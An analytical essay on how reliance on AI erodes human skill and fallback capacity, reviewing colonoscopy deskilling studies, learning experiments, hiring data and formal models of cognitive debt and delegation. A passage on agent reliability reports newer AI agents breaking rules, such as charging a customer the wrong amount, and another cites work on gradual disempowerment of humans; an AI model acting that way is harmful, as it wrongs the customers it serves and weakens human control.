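In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to argue that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the plant is usually in an abnormal state, so the operator needs more skill than routine running requires. But the operator has had less practice, because the machine handles routine running.

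Bainbridge also pointed out that the people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand. They relied on skills that the next generation would never acquire. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument applies better to some AI failures than to others. When an AI company's servers go down, its customers face the same mix of easy and hard cases that the AI was handling, so they need only the skill they had before. When an AI is working but can't solve a problem, or solves it wrongly, people get the hard cases she had in mind.

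### What pilots keep

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to see which skills they had kept after years of flying with automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though many said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. These mental skills seemed to last better in pilots who actively followed what the automation was doing.

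The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost through automation. Hand-flying skills may also be less durable than the experiment suggests. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found that airline pilots with less recent practice flew manual approaches less precisely.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review of skill-decay experiments found that mental skills fade more than physical ones when people stop using them. If so, relying on AI would erode skills more than relying on autopilot does, because nearly everything people hand over to a language model is mental work.

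### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

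The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

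But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop, because other things may have changed at the same time. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have left the doctors rushed or tired. However, the count of diagnostic examinations leaves out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less.

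A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility, since people who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. Detection was also lower with the AI switched on (25.3%) than before the AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant. Different patients would explain a drop both with and without the AI, but so would doctors who had started searching less carefully in both cases.

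Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reports that the journal later published a corrigendum that added the reason for each patient's colonoscopy, which the analysis had omitted. With adjustment for this, age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI. But the clinics had no recorded reason for 37% of patients, and the adjustment only separates patients with alarming symptoms from everyone else, so it does little to rule out a change in the mix of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could also have contributed to the drop.

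The drop was very uneven. Among the five female doctors the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also fell the most, as one would expect if their earlier figures were partly luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any growths they missed were probably mostly less advanced.

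Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar explanation, *skill reallocation*. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish study's lead researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not give definitive answers.

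A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured what happens when the AI is removed completely. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

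| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. The trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but does not exclude a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge. In the last phase, they had about 17 months more experience than in the first, which could hide some deskilling, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations.

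Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, appearing only while they were still using AI for some of their patients. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against this explanation. It followed a Japanese hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start kept improving. Growing experience may explain their improvement, so this study can't rule out a small loss either.

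A large and lasting loss of detection skill within months therefore looks unlikely. But the Polish and Japanese doctors were still examining about half of their patients without AI, so they were getting a lot of practice. None of these studies shows what happens to a doctor who uses AI for every patient for ten years.

### Never learning the skill

The experienced doctors in these studies already had skills that could fade through disuse, which is called *deskilling*. *Never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill, is more worrying for fallback capacity because someone who never learned, unlike a rusty expert, has no old knowledge to refresh.

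In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomized experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics problems. Some students had only their notes and textbooks, some also had an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version designed to give hints without giving away the answer. The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%.

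The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, although they did not think they had learned less. Students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as those without AI, so the safeguards prevented the harm, but the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. It is unclear how much the hints contributed, because the tutor version also had the teachers' solutions to work from, while the ordinary assistant got only about half of the problems right.

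Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 mostly junior programmers, in a study published by Anthropic in 2026. The programmers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library, and a random half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill they would need to check an AI's code. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

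The programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored at least 65%, while those who mostly let it do the work scored below 40%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, takes this to suggest that what people learn depends on how they use AI, not whether they use it. That may be right, but the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

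Self-selection is also a problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The researchers randomly made help cheap for some participants and expensive for others, so comparing those two groups would be a fairer test.

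Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, though they still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. Some of this is progress, since a senior developer's time is expensive and the AI answers at once. But seniors also have fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

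Taken at face value, the two randomized experiments show that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. But they tested people soon after practice, so they can't show that someone who starts out this way will never become an expert. AI may even help beginners when it directs their attention without doing the task. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, but the result is plausible, because an AI that marks a growth on the screen also shows a trainee what growths look like.

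### Fewer beginners

People can learn on the job only if somebody hires them. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier estimates of the relative decline, based on payroll records, were 13% and then 16%, according to Bauer.

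Evidence from other countries is more mixed. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In November, Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also having more trouble getting jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labor market explains part of the decline.

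Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, this would have little effect on the number of experts in the near future. Suppose that people in a profession work for 40 years and count as experts after the first ten, and that the number of beginners falls permanently by 19%. The number of experts would not change for ten years. It would be 6% lower after 20 years and 19% lower only after 40. Employers would have plenty of time to notice and hire more people. But a profession that stopped hiring beginners altogether for several years could not make up for it quickly, because every new expert takes ten years to train.

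Employment figures also don't measure how much the remaining beginners learn. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* calls the combination of fewer junior jobs and worse learning in those that remain the "skill pipeline problem". If 19% fewer people enter a profession and each ends up with 17% less skill, the total skill of new entrants falls by about a third. These numbers come from different studies and only illustrate how the two losses would multiply. A profession could also need fewer experts as AI improves, so a smaller number is not necessarily a shortage.

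### From lower skill to danger

How dangerous it is to lose a skill to AI depends on how quickly people can get it back, how much better they do with the AI than they did before it, and how often they have to manage without it. Most people are slower at long division than their grandparents were, but this does almost no harm because calculators are cheap and hardly ever fail.

Lost skills usually come back faster than people first learned them, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed for memorized lists in 1885. The Norwegian trial is consistent with doctors quickly recovering their colonoscopy skills, but they may not have lost any. There seems to be no good measurement of how quickly professionals recover after years of relying on AI. The time available to recover can range from weeks for an accountant with a tax deadline ahead to seconds for a pilot whose autopilot disconnects.

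A decline in unaided skill can also be worth accepting if AI improves results enough when it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds 8.1 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when it is off, it would have to be off for more than 57% of examinations before average detection fell below its original level.

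However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had already become worse at working without AI. If their performance had dropped by 6 points, detection with AI would be only 2.1 points above the original level, and the benefit would disappear if the AI were off for 26% of examinations. Hospital equipment should be far more dependable than that, so even on this pessimistic reading, the loss of skill offsets only part of the gain.

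This assumes that AI improves detection, which is less certain for experienced doctors. If a doctor gains nothing from the AI, even a small loss of skill leaves them worse off. AI did not help the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a randomized trial among experienced examiners in German private practices that also found no significant improvement. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reported the same result from a randomized trial among patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk.

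More detection is also only a means of preventing cancer. In a matched comparison of patients reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. This is another before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study. No randomized trial has yet shown that the AI prevents cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection.

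As AI becomes more reliable, people need their fallback skills less often, but they also get less practice from its failures. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the reduced need makes a worker's fallback skill less valuable to the firm. Bauer argues that people must do a larger share of the work themselves to keep their skill, since in his model they learn only from the AI's failures. That assumption is too strong wherever people can practice on ordinary cases.

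The length of an outage matters as well as its frequency. The hospital with four radiologists falls 340 scans further behind each day it is without its AI. After a one-day outage, it could catch up within a week by asking its radiologists to work late once the AI is back. After three months, more than 30,000 patients would be waiting. The hospital could send some of the scans to nearby hospitals, but not if they had bought the same AI and let their own radiologists go.

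## Formal models of growing reliance on AI

Whether the hospital with four radiologists made a mistake depends on how often its AI fails, how fast radiologists forget and what the hospital believes about both. Four papers from 2026 model such quantities mathematically. All of them assume that people lose skills they stop using, so none is evidence that this happens. They are more useful for working out how large the effect could become and whether it can occur without anyone being mistaken.

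### Cognitive debt

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) applies Minsky's theory to people who work with AI. In its model, each person has *cognitive capital*, the ability to do the work unaided, and *cognitive debt*, the accumulated work they produced with AI and could not have produced, checked or corrected alone. The ratio of total debt to total capital corresponds to leverage.

While the AI works, a person's output is their ability multiplied by a factor that grows with their use of AI. If the AI doubles output, someone with an ability of 10 produces 20 and someone with 5 produces 10. Ability is therefore like collateral, because it determines how much a person can get out of AI, and someone with no ability gets nothing. When the AI fails, the factor shrinks, and the person also loses an amount proportional to their debt.

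People choose how much work to hand over to AI. Handing over more raises output now, but it leaves them less to learn from and adds to the debt. Existing debt also compounds at a fixed rate, because gaps in understanding make further gaps more likely. Deliberate practice reduces the debt.

Minsky's three kinds of borrower have counterparts among people who use AI. People in a hedge position have enough ability to cover their current tasks and their accumulated debt. Those in a speculative position can do their current tasks only with AI. Those in a Ponzi position build up debt faster than they could repay it even if they practised as much as they can.

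The main result is about a calm period in which no AI crisis happens. After each period, people revise their estimate of the chance of a crisis:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 otherwise),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 and people start with an estimate of 30%, ten calm periods bring it down to about 10% and twenty to under 4%. As they worry less, they hand over more work, and debt grows relative to ability. This raises the true chance of a crisis. Perceived risk falls while true risk rises, and eventually people underestimate the danger.

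### What the falling estimate depends on

This rule makes people trust a clean record too much. Meng simulates 80 calm periods, starting from an estimated risk of 30%. With λ at 0.1, people would end up putting the risk below one in 10,000, but by the rule of three, 80 periods without a crisis show only that it is probably below about 4%.

Meng attributes the result to rational Bayesian updating in the paper's introduction, but correctly explains in the body that the updating rule is not fully Bayesian. As Meng notes there, someone who understood how debt affects the risk would not necessarily become more confident during a calm period. The rational bankers in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model did become more confident after good years, but the true odds in that model never changed.

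True risk rises in the model because it assumes that a crisis becomes more likely as debt grows relative to ability. That is plausible for errors, since fewer people can catch them. It is much less plausible for outages. Like floods behind a levee, power failures at a data center would do more harm if customers forgot how to write code, but they wouldn't become more likely.

The result also needs debt to keep growing, which happens if debt compounds at all and people practice too little to offset the growth. It doesn't depend on Meng's assumption that debt compounds faster than ability decays, since faster decay of ability would also raise the ratio. The proof leaves practice out altogether. It is also hard to believe, as the model's equations imply, that someone who gave up AI and did the work by hand would still see their old debt grow every period unless they also did special exercises.

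The simulation also breaks a condition in the paper's appendix, which requires the discount factor times the growth factor of debt to be below 1. Debt grows by 10% a period, while people discount the future by only about 5%, so the product is 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045. The future cost of a unit of unpaid debt is then infinite, so the simulated people can't be weighing that cost in the way the model describes.

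Finally, the model assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it, partly because developers train new models on AI-generated text. The result holds only if growing confidence raises AI use by more than declining quality lowers it. This condition is the least worrying, because AI has improved a great deal while its use has grown.

Meng also finds that people may respond to an AI failure by using more AI, if they have to meet strict output targets and have lost some of their own ability. They then rely on AI more heavily when the next failure comes, whereas Minsky's firms have to sell assets in a crisis, which reduces the debt of those that survive.

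Meng also finds that the people who start with the most skill can end up with the least, because they gain the most from AI and so use it the most. Meng acknowledges that this reverses if AI helps less skilled people more. Singh and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which most of the gains went to less experienced workers.

### The enrichment paradox

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a model with two equations. Its variables are human skill (*H*), the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (*D*), and the AI's capability (*K*), each between 0 and 1. The model does not include people's beliefs about risk.

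d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near mastery. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn a little. People forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. With the paper's baseline values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, people with a skill of 0.8 can delegate about a quarter of their tasks without losing skill.

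In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another. The strength of this copying is δ, which multiplies the average delegation *D̄*. People in the model don't think about the future, and copying can lead them to delegate to an AI that is slightly worse than they are.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps. Everyone started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of tasks, and the AI was unavailable in 5% of steps.

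| AI capability | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply when the AI's capability is about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. They named the paradox after a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply for the prey can destabilize both predator and prey populations.

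The equations have no threshold at 0.85. As long as *K* is below 1, people who start with enough skill and delegate little enough keep nearly all of their skill. In the paper's supplement, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of tasks stay near full skill until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to random variation in the simulation, but it also depends on how much skill people start with and how much they delegate at first.

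They also call the collapse practically irreversible. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain a skill of 0.5, and they conclude that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. But solving their equation with their own values gives about 92 steps, or 37 for people who start from a skill of 0.127. Under full delegation, skill halves every 23 steps, so recovery is not dramatically slower than the loss. People in this model could still learn, and they stay unskilled mainly because they keep delegating.

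In an extension with two skills, people who delegate one can spend the time they save on the other. Their total ability then rises slightly, but only until the AI becomes good at both.

### Skill and output when the AI sometimes fails

The paper's most surprising result is that failures make people more skilled. With *K* at 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails. If the AI is unavailable 25% of the time, skill ends at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, because each failure forces people to practice. (The supplement gives 2.3 times for the simulation of individuals.)

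People can be more skilled and still get less done. Suppose the AI completes 0.9 of the work when it is available, and people complete a share equal to their skill when it isn't. If the AI never fails, 0.9 of the work gets done. If it is unavailable a quarter of the time, the average is about 0.76, even though people are much more skilled.

We can use the same figures to test the three versions of the claim that calm makes failures worse. Suppose the AI improves so that it is unavailable 5% of the time instead of 25%. Skill falls from 0.346 to 0.16, so the share of work lost during a failure rises from 0.55 to 0.74. Failures are one-fifth as common and each loses about a third more work, so the expected loss drops from about 0.14 to 0.04. The decline in skill cancels only about 8% of the benefit. If harm is proportional to the missing work, a model designed to show catastrophic dependence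 supports the claims that failures become rarer but worse and that lost skill offsets some of the benefit, but its results are far from backfire, in which greater reliability would increase expected harm.

### A thin calibration

Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from four existing studies, each of which gave them a single number.

| Group | Assumed loss of skill | Period | Estimated rate of forgetting |
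|---|---|---|---|
| Students using ChatGPT | 17% | 4 sessions | 4.7% a session |
| Doctors doing colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks | 2% a week |
| Drivers using GPS | 30% | 36 months | 1% a month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.2% a month |

A curve with one adjustable rate can pass through any single point, so these fits can't confirm the model, as Park and colleagues recognize. The fits also leave out the learning term, which is essential to the predicted collapse.

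Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The students scored 17% lower than classmates without AI, which doesn't mean they lost skill they once had. Among the pilots, 38% failed a test, and the calculation uses this as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot. For the drivers, the loss of about 30% is derived from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory.

The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international school assessment, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores, and it performs better than two alternative models on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

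However, three parameters shared by every country can't explain why Finland scored far above Indonesia in 2003, so the model almost certainly starts each country from its own first score. If those 15 starting scores counted as parameters, as the equivalent numbers do in the rival models, this model would come last. Internet access is also a very rough measure of how much mathematics students hand to a machine. Park and colleagues accept that the pandemic and curriculum changes may also have lowered scores, and that the data can't establish a cause.

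Taken literally, the threshold also implies that skill should have been collapsing for more than three years. Park and colleagues measure the capability of real AI systems by dividing their test scores by those of human experts in general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, which was already past the threshold (a less generous estimate of its bar exam result lowers the average to 0.83). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025.

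The model can't predict how far skill should have fallen by now, because its time steps have no fixed length. At the rate estimated for colonoscopy, people who delegated everything would lose half their skill in about eight months. The trials of doctors described earlier found no decline this steep, although those doctors still did much of the work themselves. Park and colleagues also point out that test scores may overstate how much of a real job AI can do. The threshold is, as they describe it, only a hypothesis derived from the model.

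### How much fallback a firm wants

In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm judges the risk correctly but still lets the human skill it would fall back on decline. In each of two periods, the firm decides how much to involve an employee who is less capable than the AI. Involving her lowers current output but preserves skill that the firm may need in the second period.

An employee's ability to work without the AI is useful to the firm only when the AI fails. Suppose training would raise the share of work an employee can complete without the AI from 0.4 to 0.6. If the AI fails 10% of the time, the training adds 0.02 to the average share of work completed. If the AI fails 1% of the time, it adds 0.002. It is therefore rational for a firm to buy less training as the AI becomes more reliable.

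The effect can be large. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firm expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the second period and aims for a skill level of about 0.25. The same formula gives about 0.08 if the firm expects a failure rate of 30%, and the firm stops investing in skill at rates below about 10%. These failure rates are much higher than typical server outage rates, but Singh and colleagues also count cases the AI can't handle as failures.

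A more capable AI has no such effect, because the employee's extra skill adds the same amount during a failure whether the AI completes 0.7 or 0.9 of the work when it is running. With a more capable AI, the firm loses more in each failure but has no added reason to prepare for one.

In this version of the model, better reliability in the second period can't make the firm worse off. The firm could keep its old training policy and still gain, because it would need the weaker employee less often. But the firm counts only its own revenue and wages, so it ignores any harm to customers, just as a bank ignores the harm that its forced sales do to other banks.

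The results change if employees can move between two firms. Singh and colleagues assume that the market fixes pay, so employees choose the job that will build more skill, and firms involve them in the work partly to attract them. A firm whose employees cannot leave trains the least skilled most, because they are the cheapest to bring up to the modest level it wants. When employees can leave, firms may instead give the most involvement to skilled employees just below the AI's level. Firms then involve employees more as the AI becomes more capable.

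Greater reliability can increase or reduce involvement. In the paper's example, involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time. If the AI already works most of the time, making it more reliable tends to reduce involvement, much as it does without mobility.

Mobility doesn't always encourage training. When employees care little about building skill, firms train them less than they would if the employees couldn't leave. Even if two firms are identical, one may end up training employees and the other hiring them afterwards. In one example, the firm that does no training earns more, 7.73 per worker compared with 7.47.

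Singh and colleagues also describe a related model, Caosun and Aral's *The Augmentation Trap* (2026), in which a single decision-maker chooses how intensively to use AI. In this model, even a decision-maker who plans ahead can rationally choose a path that leads to a long-run loss of skill.

### The share of work that preserves skill

Singh and colleagues derive a formula for how much people must stay involved to keep their skill constant, and Bauer applies it to five occupations. Let *h* be the share of cases that people work through themselves instead of just approving the AI's answer, and π the share in which the AI fails. In the formula, φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. Learning is proportional to φπ*h* and forgetting to γ(1 − *h*). Setting the two equal gives

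*h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

As the AI gets more reliable, π falls and *h* rises, so people have to do more of the work themselves. If people learn and forget at the same rate, they must work through 77% of cases when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. An employer that followed this rule would get almost no benefit from a very reliable AI.

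These figures are based on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Bauer also considers what happens if people learn from actively checking correct output. The table shows the share of cases people must work through, again assuming that they learn and forget at equal rates.

| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach | Checking correct output teaches half as much | Checking correct output teaches equally |
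|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 61% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% | 50% |

If people learn half as much from checking as from a failure, the required share still rises with reliability, but only from 61% to 66%. If they learn equally from both, the required share does not depend on reliability.

Bauer's estimates for real occupations are just as sensitive. The required share is 92% in radiology and 75% in software development if people learn only from failures, but the figure for radiology drops to 67% if they learn half as much from checking. Bauer believes that people learn very little from checking, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The experiment shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how much they learn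 from checking a correct one.

Some evidence suggests that the high figures are too pessimistic. The Japanese doctors described earlier kept their skill while doing about half of their examinations without AI. But they also stayed closely involved when the AI was on, so they may have been practising their skill in well over half of their examinations.

The estimates also rely on rough guesses about how fast people forget, and the one for radiology draws on the contested Polish colonoscopy study. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has published a book for practitioners based on this work. These disclosed interests are a reason to look closely at a choice of assumption that makes the problem seem worse.

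### Where the models agree

All these models imply that people who hand over more work to AI become less able to do it themselves, so an AI failure of a given length does more harm. This can happen even if nobody is mistaken about the risk. The people in Park and colleagues' model never consider it, and the firm in Singh and colleagues' model judges it perfectly.

The models differ in how skill declines. In Park and colleagues' equations, people forget in proportion to the skill they have, so the loss slows down as they get worse. In Singh and colleagues' equation, the loss is proportional to the gap between the person and the AI, so it speeds up. Bauer notes that, with the values chosen for software, programmers who did none of the work themselves would have no skill left by the third period. Measuring the same people several times would show which pattern is more accurate, but a single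 before-and-after comparison fits both.

Each of the more dramatic conclusions depends on an assumption that the other models don't need. In Meng's model, perceived risk falls while true risk rises only because people learn from past crises alone and because their debt makes a crisis more likely. In Park and colleagues' model, the sudden collapse at a capability of 0.85 requires a mixture of imitation, shortsightedness and a particular starting point. The conclusion that people need to do 99% of the work by hand no longer holds once they can learn from cases that the AI gets right.

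None of the models shows that people would be better off with a less reliable AI. Meng comes closest, arguing that people use more AI than is good for society because each ignores the risk they add for everyone else. But this argument compares heavy and moderate use of the same AI, and Meng proposes taxing its use rather than making the AI fail more often.

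## The argument applied to AI, premise by premise, with objections

The case for worrying about reliable AI does not have to show that less reliable AI would be better. It can rest on six more modest premises:

1. AI is becoming reliable enough to produce calm periods.
2. People infer too much from the calm, or gain by acting as if they did.
3. They therefore rely on AI more and keep less fallback capacity.
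4. Nobody sees how far this has gone.
5. Fallback capacity takes longer to rebuild than to lose.
6. Serious failures remain possible, and one failure can hit many users at once.

If all six premises are true, the failure that eventually comes will do more harm than the same failure would have done earlier. Whether people also lose more on average depends on how much rarer failures have become.

The conclusion would follow even without a calm period if people kept less fallback capacity and serious failures still happened. The premises about calm explain why people would let that capacity shrink, and those about hidden change and slow rebuilding explain why they might not correct this in time. Each premise needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the same warning about far more extreme scenarios, where evidence for one step is easily mistaken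 for evidence of the whole chain.

### 1. AI is becoming reliable enough to produce calm

Much of 2026 was far from calm. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time one September morning, and the best models still got easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

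The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower. Random errors would also explain much of the drop to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, someone who asked 20 such questions a day would get a wrong answer about every other day.

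Rewording a question can also change the result. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but it failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the software tools fail. The newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability score had improved only slightly. The score deliberately leaves out how often a model succeeds, so a model that fails a task all five times gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds all five times. Failures can become much rarer while the score hardly changes. The newest models also broke rules, for example by charging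 a customer the wrong amount, much less often than older ones.

More importantly, a calm period depends on the failures people notice, so they can have one even with an AI that makes mistakes every day. If the person with 20 questions a day notices only one error in ten, the AI seems to fail about once every two and a half weeks. Unlike with an outage, people may never notice a plausible wrong answer.

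New models also arrive so often that none builds up a long record, but users may carry their trust from one to the next because the name and the chat window stay the same. The premise is therefore already true of some tasks, especially those where errors are hard to notice, but AI services as a whole are not yet calm.

### 2. People infer too much from calm, or gain by acting as if they did

Most people do not seem naive about AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern.

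Companies that trust AI too early can also suffer for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who also worked on the reliability study, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They point out that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

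But Narayanan and Kapoor also give a good reason to accept the premise. If a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, most of the benefit of automation disappears. They expect that people will then approve decisions without really checking them, or that a less safe competitor will win. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this to the whole economy. They argue that people could lose control over society step by step, without any AI seizing power, because companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that don't.

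The disagreement is mainly about whether careless companies suffer soon enough to deter the others. That probably depends on how easily people can trace the harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out worse, partly because it is hard to establish what harm a recommendation algorithm has done. An AI that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people is more like the algorithm than the car. The premise is most plausible in such cases, and it doesn't require anyone to misjudge the risk.

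### 3. They rely on AI more and keep less fallback

Keeping less of something rarely needed is often efficient for a company, but it may not be for everyone the company's failure would affect.

Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by letting its backup staff go. Each year there is a 1% chance of an AI failure in which their absence would cost the company $40 million and its customers another $100 million. The company's expected loss is $0.4 million a year, so it gains from the cut. Including its customers, the expected loss is $1.4 million a year, which exceeds the saving. If the customers' loss were only $20 million, the combined expected loss would be $0.6 million a year, and the cut would be worthwhile overall. Either way, the company has less fallback capacity, which is all the premise requires.

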